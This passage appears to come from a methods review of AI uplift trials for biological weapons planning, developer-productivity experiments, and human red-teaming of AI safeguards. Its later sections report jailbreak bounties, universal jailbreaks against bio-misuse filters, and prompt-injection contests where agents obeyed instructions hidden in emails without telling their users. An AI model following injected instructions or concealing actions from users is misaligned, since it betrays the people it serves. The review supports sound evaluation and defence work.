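### A ten-person pilot and the case for description

*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) reports a much smaller study at Los Alamos National Laboratory. Ten employees with no laboratory experience tried to make bacteria produce a harmless protein, which takes about three days. Five had OpenAI's o1 model and the internet, and five had only the internet. On the first attempt, three people with AI succeeded, compared with one without it. After a second attempt, the totals were four with AI and three without it.

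If AI made no difference, chance alone would produce a first-attempt gap at least this favourable to AI about one time in four. The figures after the second attempt are harder to interpret, because staff had helped people who got stuck. Romero-Severson and colleagues accept that the study is too small to establish an effect, and argue that uplift studies should not aim for statistical significance at all. They think people differ too much in aptitude and motivation, and success is too hard to measure, for a formal test to be worthwhile. They would rather record in detail what people do at each stage, where they get stuck, and how the model helps or misleads them.

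In early sessions with a version of ChatGPT that used video and sound, the model's instructions often included pressing a red button on equipment that had none. Switching to o1 seemed to solve this, but some users complained that its long answers slowed them down. Observing the sessions revealed both problems, which a success rate alone would not have shown. They matter for how quickly uplift might grow, because a developer could fix them without improving the model's knowledge of biology.

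However, a regulator cannot tell from a description whether a model doubles the number of people who succeed. Active Site's trial suggests that a study can combine description with a formal test. Its formal test ruled out the large effect that forecasters expected, and its records of individual steps and conversations showed where AI helped and where it failed. Detailed records are also the best thing a small study can produce, so the Los Alamos argument is right for a group of ten but much less convincing for a group of 150.

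Romero-Severson and colleagues also recommend choosing a task that very few people in the control group can complete, so that AI has room to make a difference. Active Site's core sequence met that condition, but the result was still unclear because very few people with AI completed it either. Romero-Severson and colleagues more usefully suggest splitting the work into parts that people can attempt even after failing an earlier one, so that everyone contributes data on every part.

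### Company trials and their control groups

The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (July 2025) listed a trial of this kind for only one of seven leading developers, Anthropic. Groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring biological weapons. The control group had basic internet resources, and the other group also had a version of Claude without safeguards. The consulting firm Deloitte graded the plans. This trial produced the ratio of 2.53 for Claude Opus 4.

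Anthropic later ran a trial with biologists who had doctorates but no background in biological weapons or defence. For its 2026 system card on Claude Mythos Preview, it gave them 16 hours to write a complete plan for producing a virus that is difficult to make and already described in print. Graders checked each plan for 18 critical errors, any one of which would make it fail. Plans written with Mythos Preview contained 4.3 of these errors on average, compared with 6.6 for plans written with the older Claude Opus 4.6. The Mythos Preview plans also scored significantly higher than the control group's, averaging about 64% compared with 37%.

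Even the best plan had two critical errors. Anthropic had decided that an average below 1.8 would be notable, and the actual average was well above that. The model did about as well alone, averaging 4.0 critical errors over five runs. As in the study by Zhang and colleagues, people seem to have added little to what the model could already do.

The control group in this trial had six people, and Anthropic compared both Mythos Preview and Opus 4.6 with the same six. They appear to be different people from the 11 controls in an earlier trial of Claude Opus 4.5. Anthropic did not say whether it recruited them for the Mythos Preview trial or had already used them to test Opus 4.6. The group's small size is a bigger problem than this uncertainty, because with 12 people in one group and six in the other, the 95% interval for the difference between their average scores extends about one standard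 deviation in each direction, so only a large effect would be detectable.

Comparisons between separate trials are even weaker. Plans written with Opus 4.5 averaged 5.6 critical errors, fewer than plans written with its successor, Opus 4.6. Opus 4.6 was probably not worse. Participants in the Opus 4.5 trial could spread their 16 hours over four days instead of three, and with ten people using each model, a difference of one error could easily be chance.

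Several of Anthropic's more recent exercises had no control group, as the table shows, so the "uplift" in some of them is a judgement by graders or participants rather than a measured difference.

| Model | Exercise | People with the model | Internet-only group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | Weapons acquisition plan | 8 to 10 | 8 to 10 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Virus production plan | 10 | 11, its own |
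| Claude Opus 4.6 | Virus production plan | 10 | 6 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Virus production plan | 12 | The same 6 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Catastrophic scenario | 10 | None reported |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Catastrophic scenario | Five teams of three | None reported |
| Claude Mythos 5 and 5.1 | Crop protection strategy | Six, then five biologists, each with an AI specialist | None reported |

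Anthropic reported that teams in the Mythos 5 scenario exercise rated their own uplift as moderate to high at most stages, but that every plan had critical gaps. The ratings may be too generous, because people planning something they have never done may not know how far they would have got without help. Zhang and colleagues could at least mark their participants' answers. For chemical weapons, Anthropic did report significant uplift for non-experts over a group with only the internet.

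The crop protection exercise instead tested whether a model can replace a specialist. Pairs of one biologist and one skilled AI user designed a defence against an engineered rice disease. With Mythos 5, two of the three teams without a specialist in plant disease beat all three teams that had one. If all six teams were equally good, this would happen by chance one time in five. In the September 2026 card for Mythos 5.1, Anthropic reported a later exercise in which the teams with specialists did slightly better, though graders couldn't reliably tell the two kinds of team apart. Both results are consistent with the model making up for most of the missing expertise. But every team had the model, so neither exercise can show how large the gap would have been without it. Anthropic relied on opinion for that. Graders of the Mythos 5 exercise estimated that the work would have taken 40 to 95 working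 days without AI, and seven of the nine participants who rated the task in the later exercise thought it would have been impossible.

Amazon's study of attack planning, described in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework*, used fresh control groups. Participants were not experts, though in most fields they had taken at least one relevant course. One group planned with the model from the start, and two planned without it. On the second day, one of those two received the model and revised its plans. Specialists then graded the plans without knowing which group had written each one. Amazon did not confirm an effect in biology that was both statistically significant and large enough to matter. It confirmed such an effect only for radiological weapons.

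The design separates help with writing a plan from help with improving one, which is useful because a real attacker might already have a draft. But no group revised its plans on the second day without the model, so any improvement could come partly from the extra day.

### Are novices the right people to test?

Critics of the Active Site trial argue that novices are the wrong group to worry about. Experts know what to ask a model and can spot its mistakes, so they should benefit from a new capability well before novices do. A company that waits for novices to succeed would therefore notice the danger late. Past attackers also had training. Members of Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that tried to make biological weapons, had scientific degrees, and a senior biodefence researcher was probably behind the 2001 anthrax letters. These critics worry most about someone with some expertise who lacks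 one or two pieces of knowledge, because that is the kind of gap a model fills best.

The usual reply is that novices far outnumber experts. Suppose that one person in a million would kill on a huge scale if they could. That would be 300 people among 300 million Americans, but only 0.2 among the some 200,000 with doctorates in biology. An expert would have to be 1,500 times as likely to succeed as a novice for the two groups to pose equal danger.

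The difference in skill could offset that factor. If a novice has almost no chance of completing a real attack, an expert could well be thousands of times more likely to succeed. The calculation also leaves out the many people in between, such as those with an undergraduate degree in biology. And it compares the total danger from each group, whereas uplift depends on how much AI changes each group's chances. The number of novices is a good reason to keep testing them, but experts could still become dangerous first.

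Evidence on who gains more from AI help is thin and mixed. OpenAI's 2024 study found a larger gain for biologists than for students, but neither gain was significant. Anthropic's chemistry testers found Mythos 5 more capable when the user had more expertise. But several of the experts who tested Mythos Preview thought it helped most where the user knew least, although one warned that people may fail to notice errors outside their own field. Active Site found no sign that prior biology experience changed how AI affected people's success in growing cells, but all its participants were near-beginners.

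A laboratory trial with experts would help settle this, but nobody appears to have published one. METR gives several reasons why it would be harder than a trial with novices. Experts are difficult to recruit, success is hard to define when the goal is new research instead of an established procedure, and the work could be dangerous enough to need closer supervision. Experts also differ greatly, so two small groups could be unequal before the trial starts.

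One solution to this last problem is a crossover design, in which each expert does two matched tasks, one with AI and one without, and half of them start with AI. If the correlation between a person's two scores is $\rho$, and the first task does not affect the second, the number of people needed compared with an ordinary two-group trial is

$$\frac{N_{\text{crossover}}}{N_{\text{two groups}}} = \frac{1-\rho}{2}$$

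With a correlation of 0.6, a crossover trial would need 30 experts where an ordinary trial needs 150. But this assumes that the first task doesn't affect performance on the second. Someone who learns a technique from the model in the first task will still know it when working without the model in the second, which would make AI look less useful than it is. The two tasks must also be equally hard without being so similar that practice on one helps with the other.

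Anthropic's planning exercises used models from 2026, but no repeat of the Active Site trial with such models appears to have been published by early December 2026. METR has proposed running similar trials every six months. When Parry and colleagues asked forecasters what a 2026 repeat would find, the median forecast for the AI group was a completion rate of 7%, rising to 11% by 2030. A trial with 77 people in each group would be unlikely to detect a difference between either figure and the control group's 6.6%. Unless models have improved far more than those forecasters expected, a repeat would need more participants or would have to rely mainly on the intermediate steps.

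## Controlled trials of AI help in software and AI research

The novices in Active Site's control group worked for eight weeks without AI. In software, people willing to do this have become hard to find because many programmers now rely on AI every day.

Safety evaluators care how fast programmers work because AI companies make new models largely by writing code and running experiments. If AI greatly speeds up this work, dangerous capabilities could arrive sooner, and developers would have less time to test each model and improve its safeguards. Before the release of Claude Opus 5.5, METR (2026) asked whether the model would dramatically accelerate AI research at Anthropic, and whether AI had already done so during the model's development. METR tested the model on five tasks, but such tests can't show how much faster researchers work with the model. Company records might show this, but outsiders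 rarely see them in full. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*.

### The first trial: slower with AI

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports METR's first trial. METR recruited 16 developers who had worked on large open-source projects for an average of five years. Each developer listed real tasks, such as bugs to fix, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. METR then used a simulated coin flip to decide whether the developer could use AI for each task. The developers did 246 tasks, which took two hours on average, and METR paid them $150 an hour. When they could use AI, they mostly used Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet in the code editor Cursor.

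The effect of AI is the percentage change in the average time per task:

$$S = \frac{\text{average time with AI allowed}}{\text{average time without AI}} - 1$$

A value of −50% means that tasks take half as long with AI. The trial's estimate was +19%, with a 95% interval from +2% to +39%, so AI slowed these developers down.

Because the developers defined their tasks before the coin flip, AI could not improve the result just by producing more code. Earlier field studies had found gains of 14% to 51% using measures such as lines of code or pull requests (changes that a programmer submits for review). AI can raise those counts by making code wordier or by leading people to split the same work into smaller pieces. METR also randomized tasks rather than developers, so it could compare each developer's work with and without AI, as in a crossover trial. This is valuable in a study with only 16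 developers.

Hardly anyone had expected a slowdown. The developers forecast that AI would cut their time by 24%, and after the trial they still believed it had saved them 20%. Economics experts had predicted a 39% cut, and machine learning experts 38%.

The result applies to a narrow group of developers who knew their code extremely well and worked to high standards. Fewer than half had used Cursor before. Becker and colleagues noted that AI might help in other settings, or in the same setting once models improved.

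The trial's evidence for a slowdown is also weaker than its fame suggests. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation*, published a year after the trial, calls for a significance level of 0.005 for new causal claims, rather than the usual 0.05. The trial's confidence interval implies a p-value of about 0.03. With the same estimate, METR would have needed roughly 400 tasks instead of 246 to meet that standard. The trial is much stronger evidence against the large speed-ups that experts predicted, because even the favourable end of the interval is a 2% slowdown.

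### The repeat: developers who would not work without AI

In August 2025, METR began a larger trial with newer tools. Ten of the original developers returned and 47 joined, and together they worked on more than 800 tasks in 143 code repositories. METR cut the pay to $50 an hour. METR (2026) reported the estimates separately for the two groups:

| Trial | Developers | Change in task time with AI | 95% interval |
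|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2025 | 16 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Late 2025, returning | 10 | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| Late 2025, new | 47 | −4% | −15% to +9% |

Although neither of the later estimates differs significantly from zero, a gap as large as that between +19% and −18% would arise by chance only about one time in 40 if the two estimates were independent. Better AI could explain the change, but the pay and the mix of tasks had also changed, and six of the original developers had not returned.

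METR considered the new data an unreliable guide to how much AI helped, mainly because of who took part and which tasks they submitted. More developers than before declined to join because they did not want to do half their work without AI. One original participant was torn about returning, explaining, "I really like using AI!" Among those who took part, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI. One avoided tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take the developer 20. The lower pay probably made this worse, but METR thought the main cause was developers' higher expectations of AI.

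Other problems arose after the coin flip. Some developers were less likely to finish a task if they had to do it without AI, and one finished none of those tasks. Developers who ran several AI agents at once, or did other work while an agent was busy, found it hard to say how long a task had taken. Some also said that the quality of their finished work, including how much testing or documentation they added, depended on whether they had AI.

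### How withheld tasks hide a speed-up

Suppose a developer has 100 tasks that would each take four hours without AI. With AI, 60 would take 3.6 hours each and the other 40 would take one hour each. These figures and the results in the table are invented.

| Tasks the developer submits | Average time without AI | Average time with AI | Time saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 100 | 4 hours | 2.56 hours | 36% |
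| The 60 ordinary ones and 10 of the others | 4 hours | 3.23 hours | 19% |
| Only the 60 ordinary ones | 4 hours | 3.6 hours | 10% |

AI cuts this developer's total working time by 36%, but a trial could find a saving of only 10%, which would be accurate for the tasks the developer submitted but far too low for all of their work. Randomisation and a larger number of tasks would not correct this, because randomisation can only balance the tasks that developers submit.

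Unfinished tasks are worse in one respect, because they bias the comparison even for the tasks in the trial. If half the tasks take two hours without AI and half take six, and AI halves both times, the true saving is 50%. But if developers without AI abandon all the six-hour tasks, the completed tasks average two hours in both groups, and AI seems to save no time. METR's analysis adjusts for how long developers expected each task to take, which removes much of this bias, but it can't correct for tasks that people abandon because they turn out harder than expected.

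METR published its data, so others could look for signs of what was missing. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, by the pseudonymous blogger TFD (2026), estimated that AI reduced the time taken by 6% across the whole sample. The saving was 12% on tasks where developers had predicted that AI would save at least an hour, and 5% on other tasks. The developer who gained most saved an estimated 25%. TFD calculated that the overall saving would be about 20% if half of the tasks and developers were missing and the missing ones resembled those at the high end of the data.

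TFD chose assumptions that favoured a large effect and did not offer 20% as a best guess. Nor is 20% an upper limit, because a task that takes two hours with AI and 20 hours without it is a 90% saving, far more than TFD could estimate from the tasks developers submitted. METR thought it likely that AI sped developers up more in early 2026 than a year before. The evidence supports that but gives little indication of how much more.

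### Ways to keep an unaided group

METR has suggested shorter and more intensive trials, possibly with higher pay. Higher pay would help, but probably not enough on its own. If METR is right that most of the reluctance came from what developers expected of AI, going back to $150 an hour would bring back only some of the missing people and tasks. The developers who gain most from AI would be the last to return, because they lose the most by working without it.

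A developer who would refuse to give up AI for months might agree to a one-day trial. However, such a short trial can include only tasks that fit into a day, so it misses any benefit that builds up over a long project. It could also overstate AI's benefit. One of METR's participants compared working without AI to walking across a city after getting used to taking an Uber. People who have reorganised their work around AI may be slower without it than they were before they ever used it. The trial would then measure what they lose when AI is suddenly taken away, which could be more than AI originally added.

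Another remedy is to give everyone the same task. Developers then can't hold back the tasks where AI helps most, though they can still refuse to take part. But set tasks can be very unlike real work. Becker and colleagues cite two earlier experiments with set tasks, which found speed-ups of 56% and 21%. In the first, people had to write a very simple web server, which requires no knowledge of an existing project and probably appeared many times in the models' training data. Automatic scoring can also make AI look better than it is. According to METR's *Notes*, project maintainers would reject roughly half of the AI-written changes that pass the automatic tests in a popular coding benchmark.

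METR could also assign people instead of tasks, so that each participant uses AI for everything or for nothing. Participants would then have less reason to be selective about tasks. But METR expects more people would refuse to join, since half of them would have to give up AI completely. The trial would also need more participants, because METR could no longer compare each developer's work with and without AI.

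Anthropic's *Can coding agents accelerate social science?* (2026) describes a trial that avoided refusals by recruiting researchers who had not yet adopted coding agents. In March 2026, Anthropic gave 400 randomly chosen social scientists two months of free access to Claude Code, its coding agent, and then surveyed them and a control group over six months. Those with access started 14% more empirical projects but did not submit or post more papers. Six months may be too short for a new project to become a paper, so the trial does not show whether they did more research or only started more projects.

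The control group in this trial could also use AI, and many of its members did. For data cleaning, 34% of the people with free access used AI, compared with 25% of the control group. For analysis, the figures were 42% and 35%. The trial therefore measured the effect of offering people a coding agent, which can be far smaller than the effect of using one. If AI halved the time its users spent on data cleaning, the average time in the group with free access would be only about 5% lower than in the control group at these rates of use. To detect the effect as reliably as a trial in which everyone with access used AI and nobody in the control group did, Anthropic would need more than 100 times as many people, because the required number is inversely proportional to the square of the difference in use.

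The guidelines for randomised trials list this kind of contamination among the threats to a trial's internal validity, meaning its ability to show that AI caused the difference. They recommend monitoring what participants use, as Anthropic's surveys did, but monitoring only reveals contamination and doesn't prevent it. Recruiting non-adopters also excludes enthusiasts, as METR's repeat did by accident, and non-adopters are becoming scarcer. Among the quantitative social scientists Anthropic surveyed, regular use of coding agents rose from 20% to 40% between March and October 2026.

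### Surveys and records of ordinary work

Surveys asking people how much AI helps them are cheap and don't require anyone to work without it. In a survey that METR (2026) published in May, the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. The median estimates of how much AI increased the value of their work were lower, at 1.4 to 2 times. METR expected the speedup to be larger than the increase in value, partly because people with AI do some tasks that would not have been worth doing by hand.

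The respondents also put the value of their work in March 2025 at 1.3 times what it would have been without AI. That was during METR's first trial, when developers believed that AI reduced the time their work took by 20%, but it actually increased it by 19%. They overestimated their speed with AI by a factor of about 1.5. If the survey respondents made the same mistake, their threefold speed-up would really be twofold. But the error need not stay the same as tools improve, so correcting surveys requires the kind of trial that they are supposed to replace.

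The wider literature has a similar problem. *Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results* (2026), a review of research on AI coding assistants, found 187 different measures of productivity and related outcomes. A typical study used about five of them. Positive effects were more common in people's perceptions than in objective or statistically tested results. Objective results also differ between studies. *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents* (2026), a study of Microsoft's introduction of two such agents, notes that some randomised field experiments found a significant increase in merged pull requests (those a project accepts), while others found no significant change.

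Companies also have detailed records of what people do with AI, but these don't show what the same people would have done without it. METR's Amy Deng analysed 5,305 transcripts of METR's technical staff using Claude Code, but used them only to set an upper bound on the productivity gain. The time staff would have needed to do the same work without AI can overstate the time saved, because they might have skipped some of that work.

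Thomas Kwa, also at METR, started from a figure that Anthropic had reported, that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day as before AI. Eight times as much code does not mean eight times as much research, since researchers also have to choose experiments and interpret the results. To allow for this, METR (2026) used a standard formula from economics:

$$U = \left[\beta\, g^{\,\sigma-1} + (1-\beta)\right]^{1/(\sigma-1)}$$

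Here $U$ is the researcher's overall uplift as a ratio, $\beta$ is the share of time coding took before AI, and $g$ is how many times as fast coding is now. $\sigma$ describes how easily more code can make up for less of the other work. Suppose coding took half of a researcher's time and is now four times as fast. If code can't replace any other work, $\sigma$ is zero and the uplift is 1.6. If code can replace other work fairly easily and $\sigma$ is 2, the uplift is 2.5.

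Nobody knows the right value of $\sigma$ for AI research, so METR tried a range. The formula is useful for any estimate of coding speed, including one from a trial, because it shows how much the overall gain depends on the rest of the job. Kwa concluded that coding agents alone had plausibly more than doubled what individual researchers at Anthropic could do. But this conclusion rests on comparing code output before and after AI, with no control group, and AI can increase the amount of code without increasing useful work as much.

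### Comparing a newer model with an older one

In November 2026, METR tried a design in which every participant has AI. For this pilot study, reported in *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), Michal Bravansky and Khalid Mahamud randomly assigned participants to Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6. Participants had eight hours of active working time to speed up the same program, which fine-tunes a model (trains an existing model further). Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what those with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up.

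This removes the main reasons the 2025 repeat failed, because participants don't have to work without AI and can't hold back tasks. By the guidelines' standards, it is a much cleaner comparison than Anthropic's trial with social scientists, because the two groups use specific versions of a model on identical work. A program's running time is also an objective measure, unlike a participant's opinion of the model.

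The pilot's weakness is its narrow scope. The 1.8 figure comes from a single task with a clear numerical goal, which tends to suit AI agents better than messier work does. A different research task might give a much larger or smaller speed-up. METR also published the pilot as a research note, which gets less review than its main reports. Under the guidelines, a single study is evidence about one particular combination of people, task and model, and this applies especially to a pilot on one task.

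The speed-up also depends on which result people are timed to reach. Suppose that a program takes 60 minutes to run at the start, and that people with the older model cut this to 20 minutes after eight hours of work. People with the newer model reach 20 minutes after 4.4 hours, but then run out of easy improvements and end the day at 18. (The run times are invented, but the working times are not.) People with the newer model reach the older model's result 1.8 times as fast, but their program takes only 10% less time to run at the end of the day. Both figures are correct, but the first would exaggerate how much further the research had got by then.

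Counting active human time has a similar effect. A model that can work unattended for an hour saves human time even if the job takes just as long overall. Active time is the right measure if researchers' time limits progress, but not if they are mostly waiting for computers.

The most important loss is the comparison with no AI at all. Let $T_0$ be the time that people need without AI, and $T_{old}$ and $T_{new}$ the times with the older and newer models. The total speed-up is

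$$\frac{T_0}{T_{new}} = \frac{T_0}{T_{old}} \times \frac{T_{old}}{T_{new}}$$

METR's pilot estimated only the last factor, 1.8. If people with Opus 4.6 were already 1.5 times as fast as they would be without AI, the total speed-up with Fable 5 is 2.7. If Opus 4.6 instead slowed them down as much as early-2025 AI tools did in METR's first trial, the total is about 1.5. The pilot's results fit both cases. The last factor is enough to show whether research is speeding up from one model to the next, but estimating how far AI has already accelerated research requires both factors.

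There is some evidence that the missing factor is the larger one. On 12 June 2026, a US export-control order cut off access to Fable 5 for about two and a half weeks, and most of the developers who had been using it in Claude Code went back to Claude Opus 4.8. Yining Hua of Harvard used this as a natural experiment. According to Pipeline Mag's *A Better Coding Model Didn't Get Developers More Work Merged* (2026), an AI-generated summary of Hua's paper, the switch barely changed developers' merge rates. Five model upgrades during 2026 did not reliably increase merged work either, but it rose far more after developers started using a coding agent at all.

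Hua's findings don't contradict METR's pilot. Opus 4.8 is newer than the Opus 4.6 that METR used, so the gap between the models was probably smaller in Hua's study. How much work gets merged also depends on how quickly other people review it, which a better model doesn't necessarily change. The comparison between developers who adopt agents and those who don't is weaker evidence, because developers choose when to adopt and may do so just as they start a busy project. But if the pattern is even roughly right, a series of trials that each compare one model with the previous one would miss most of what AI has done for programmers.

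METR could recover the missing factor by adding an unaided group to the same fixed task. Eight hours without AI is much less to ask than the months of mixed work in its 2025 trial, though some people would still refuse, and those who agreed would be out of practice. METR would not have to repeat the unaided group for every new model. It could multiply a good estimate of how much Opus 4.6 helps on a task by the gains of later models on the same task, as long as the older models remained available and the task still had room for improvement.

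## Red-teaming by people

Active Site ran its trial on models without the filters that the public versions have. The danger of a released model also depends on how hard its safeguards are to defeat, which red-teamers test.

### What people add to stored attacks

Replaying old attacks against a new model takes little effort, but it only shows how well the model resists attacks that people devised for other models. In *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) analysed a contest in which 464 people attacked 13 models, and then replayed 2,679 of the successful attacks. None of the replayed attacks that had succeeded against Alibaba's Qwen3 VL worked on Claude Opus 4.5. A test set made from those attacks would have given Opus 4.5 a perfect score, although people had successfully attacked it in 13 of 37 scenarios.

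The replayed attacks succeeded 45% of the time against Gemini 2.5 Pro but only 16% against its successor, Gemini 3 Pro, which was not in the contest. The comparison is slightly biased against Gemini 2.5 Pro because the collection included attacks chosen for having beaten it. Without those attacks, of which there were at most 369, its rate would still be at least 36%, so Gemini 3 Pro is more resistant to old attacks. People have to make new attacks aimed at Gemini 3 Pro to find out how well it resists them.

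Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) says that the company's new safeguards blocked 99.7% of about 10,000 test prompts made from known attacks. Red-teamers still found several ways to extract restricted information, though most of the answers they got were much worse than an unguarded model's.

### Government specialists

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body, attacks AI safeguards in partnership with the companies that build them. Its testers look for universal jailbreaks, which work across a range of harmful requests. By late 2025, they had found one in every system they tested, according to UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*. Every system would fail a pass-or-fail test, so the time an expert needs to find a jailbreak is more informative.

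UK AISI tested the safeguards against biological misuse in two leading systems released six months apart. An expert defeated the first system's safeguards in 10 minutes using a publicly known weakness. Defeating the second's took more than seven hours, about 40 times as long, and required a new attack. This is good evidence that some of these safeguards have improved, but it comes from only two systems. UK AISI also found that basic, widely available attacks could still defeat other recent systems, and that safeguards on requests outside biology were often much easier to defeat.

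### Open competitions

In March and April 2025, the security company Gray Swan and UK AISI ran a month-long contest to make AI agents break their rules in 44 simulated scenarios. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports that almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts, of which more than 62,000 succeeded. Participants succeeded against all 22 models in every scenario. Automated judges scored the attacks, and government experts handled appeals.

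Gray Swan (2025) lists attack success rates from 1.5% of attempts against the best Claude model to 6.5% against the weakest model, Llama 3.3 70B. The $171,800 in prizes went to 161 people and came to less than $3 per successful attack. The top five attackers tied at 924 distinct successes each, which equals 21 models times 44 scenarios. They had probably beaten every combination that counted, so the contest couldn't measure how much more they could have done.

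Dziemian and colleagues analysed a successor to this contest, which ran for three weeks and offered $40,000 in prizes. Participants hid instructions in material that an agent would read, such as an email, and succeeded if the agent carried them out without telling its user. They made 271,588 attempts, and 8,648 succeeded. Success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. These rates depend on what counts as an attempt, because participants could try an attack several times before submitting it for judging. The 8,648 successes are 3.2% of all attempts but 12.8% of submissions.

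For every model, successes grew roughly in proportion to attempts, so participants showed no sign of running out of attacks that worked. But many successes were small variations on one idea. One participant wrote 63 nearly identical attacks that together worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models.

Dziemian and colleagues describe their success rates as an upper bound because participants knew more about the agent's task than most real attackers would. But the rates average over beginners and experts, so a real attacker as skilled as the best participants could succeed much more often.

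Gray Swan has repeated this contest with newer models. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the AI company Reflection, lists five more rounds between early 2026 and August. It also describes a new three-week bounty for attacks on the software that runs agents in real products. Reflection is sponsoring the bounty with other AI companies.

### Standing reward programmes

Anthropic and OpenAI both pay outsiders to find universal jailbreaks that could help someone make weapons. Anthropic's first such programme tested a prototype of its Constitutional Classifiers, separate models that check requests and answers for dangerous content. According to Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers*, 183 active participants spent more than 3,000 hours over two months trying to break the prototype, for rewards of up to $15,000. None found a single jailbreak that got answers to all ten forbidden questions.

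In February 2025, Anthropic opened an eight-question challenge to the public for a week. HackerOne's *How Anthropic's Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test* reports 339 participants and more than 300,000 chats. Anthropic paid $55,000 to four teams, one of which had a universal jailbreak. In its safeguards report, Anthropic estimated that the four successful red-teamers each needed at least 33 hours, and 50 on average.

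On seven of the eight questions, the answers from successful attacks contained fewer of the key details, on average, than an unguarded model's answers. One reason is that participants moved on as soon as an answer passed. UK AISI's specialists, by contrast, found jailbreaks that produced answers almost as accurate as an unguarded model's. A programme that pays participants for reaching a pass mark can therefore understate how much information a determined attacker would get.

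*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports four further rounds of red-teaming at Anthropic, with rewards of up to $35,000. It counts a weakness as high-risk if a single attack got the model to answer more than five of eight questions with at least half the detail of an unguarded model. The intervals in this table are calculated from the paper's counts.

| Safeguard | Attempts | High-risk weaknesses | Per million attempts (95% interval) | Attacks that answered all eight |
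|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier design | 695,000 | 13 | 18.7 (10 to 32) | 4 |
| Monitor that reads answers in context | 226,000 | 2 | 8.8 (1.1 to 32) | 1 |
| Cheaper two-stage version | 569,000 | 5 | 8.8 (2.9 to 21) | 0 |
| Production version | 198,000 | 1 | 5.1 (0.1 to 28) | 0 |

The production version has the lowest rate, but that rate is based on a single weakness. If this version were no better than the earliest design, a result at least this good would occur about one time in seven. Anthropic also changed the model behind the safeguards, the reward rules and half of the questions over the same period. The safeguards probably did improve, but these figures can't show by how much.

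OpenAI began with a bounty for its ChatGPT agent in July 2025. OpenAI's *GPT-5 Bio Bug Bounty Program* (2025) then offered $25,000 for the first universal jailbreak to answer ten questions, and its *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) offered the same amount for five. In July 2026, OpenAI (2026) made the bounty an ongoing private programme and doubled the reward to $50,000. The announcements give the terms but not how many people took part or what they found, which makes them much less informative than Anthropic's results.

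### What "nothing found" can support

Suppose that red-teamers find universal jailbreaks at a steady rate of $r$ per hour. The chance that they find none in $N$ hours is $e^{-rN}$. Setting this to 5% gives the highest rate that is still consistent with finding nothing, at 95% confidence:

$$r_{max} = \frac{\ln 20}{N} \approx \frac{3}{N}$$

Red-teamers tested the production version for an estimated 1,736 hours without finding a universal jailbreak. This rules out rates above about one universal jailbreak per 580 hours, but ten people working full time would put in 580 hours in a week and a half.

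Even this limited claim applies only to attackers like the ones who took part. If person $i$ works for $h_i$ hours and finds jailbreaks at a rate of $r_i$, then

$$P(\text{none found}) = e^{-\sum_i r_i h_i}$$

In a hypothetical example, red-teamers spend 1,000 hours on a system. Of those hours, 980 come from people who would never succeed and 20 from a specialist who needs 50 hours on average. The specialist has worked 0.4 of that average, so the chance of finding no jailbreak is e^−0.4, or 67%. The developer could truthfully report 1,000 hours without a jailbreak for a system that a specialist can typically defeat in little more than a working week.

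Similarly, participants in the reward programme for Anthropic's two-stage version made 569,000 attempts without finding a universal jailbreak, but experts outside the programme then found several. Cunningham and colleagues note that this took substantial effort and automated tools.

The formula also treats all of a person's hours as equally productive, but people have to learn how a system behaves before they can defeat it. The 3,000 hours spent on Anthropic's prototype come to about 16 per active participant, half of what the fastest successful person needed in the public challenge. The systems were different, but unless a few people worked most of those hours, hardly anyone may have spent long enough to succeed. The same total hours would be a harder test if fewer people each worked longer, such as ten people working 100 hours each instead of 100 people working ten.

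Pay affects who takes part and how long they persist. Anthropic calculated that its top reward of $26,000 works out to $520 an hour for a skilled person who needs 50 hours. But only four of the 339 people in the public challenge answered every question. Someone with those odds would earn about $300 on average for the whole effort, so the reward mainly attracts people who are already confident they will succeed.

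Rewards also affect whether people report what they find. Someone with a working jailbreak could sell it instead, and Anthropic pays outside firms to watch for black markets in jailbreaks. It acknowledges that its programme would be less effective if jailbreaks were worth more elsewhere. OpenAI paid the full GPT-5 reward only to the first person to succeed, which gave everyone else less reason to keep looking once they thought someone had won.

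### Why red-team results age

A weakness can disappear soon after someone reports it. In one test, Anthropic trained its classifiers on variations of the first half of a set of past attacks, and the success rate of the later half fell from 11% to 0.53%. Training took 30 to 40 minutes and evaluation one or two hours, though deployment could take days. The training also made the classifiers block more harmless requests. On one set of advanced biology questions, the share wrongly blocked rose from 17.9% to 21.5%.

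Some attacks expose design flaws, which Anthropic expects to take weeks or months to fix. For most other attacks, a count of known weaknesses may be out of date within days.

When testers find nothing, that result also stops applying once the developer changes the system. Anthropic warned that the classifiers it deployed were smaller than those tested in its public challenge and could be less robust. OpenAI's programme was due to stop testing GPT-5.5 in late July 2026, about three months after applications opened, leaving only GPT-5.6 in scope.

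Attackers also get better at breaking the same system over time. In early 2025, few people had experience attacking classifiers like Anthropic's, and Anthropic expected attackers to adapt. The 50 hours that successful participants needed then is therefore a poor guide to how long breaking the same system would take today.

### People compared with automated attackers

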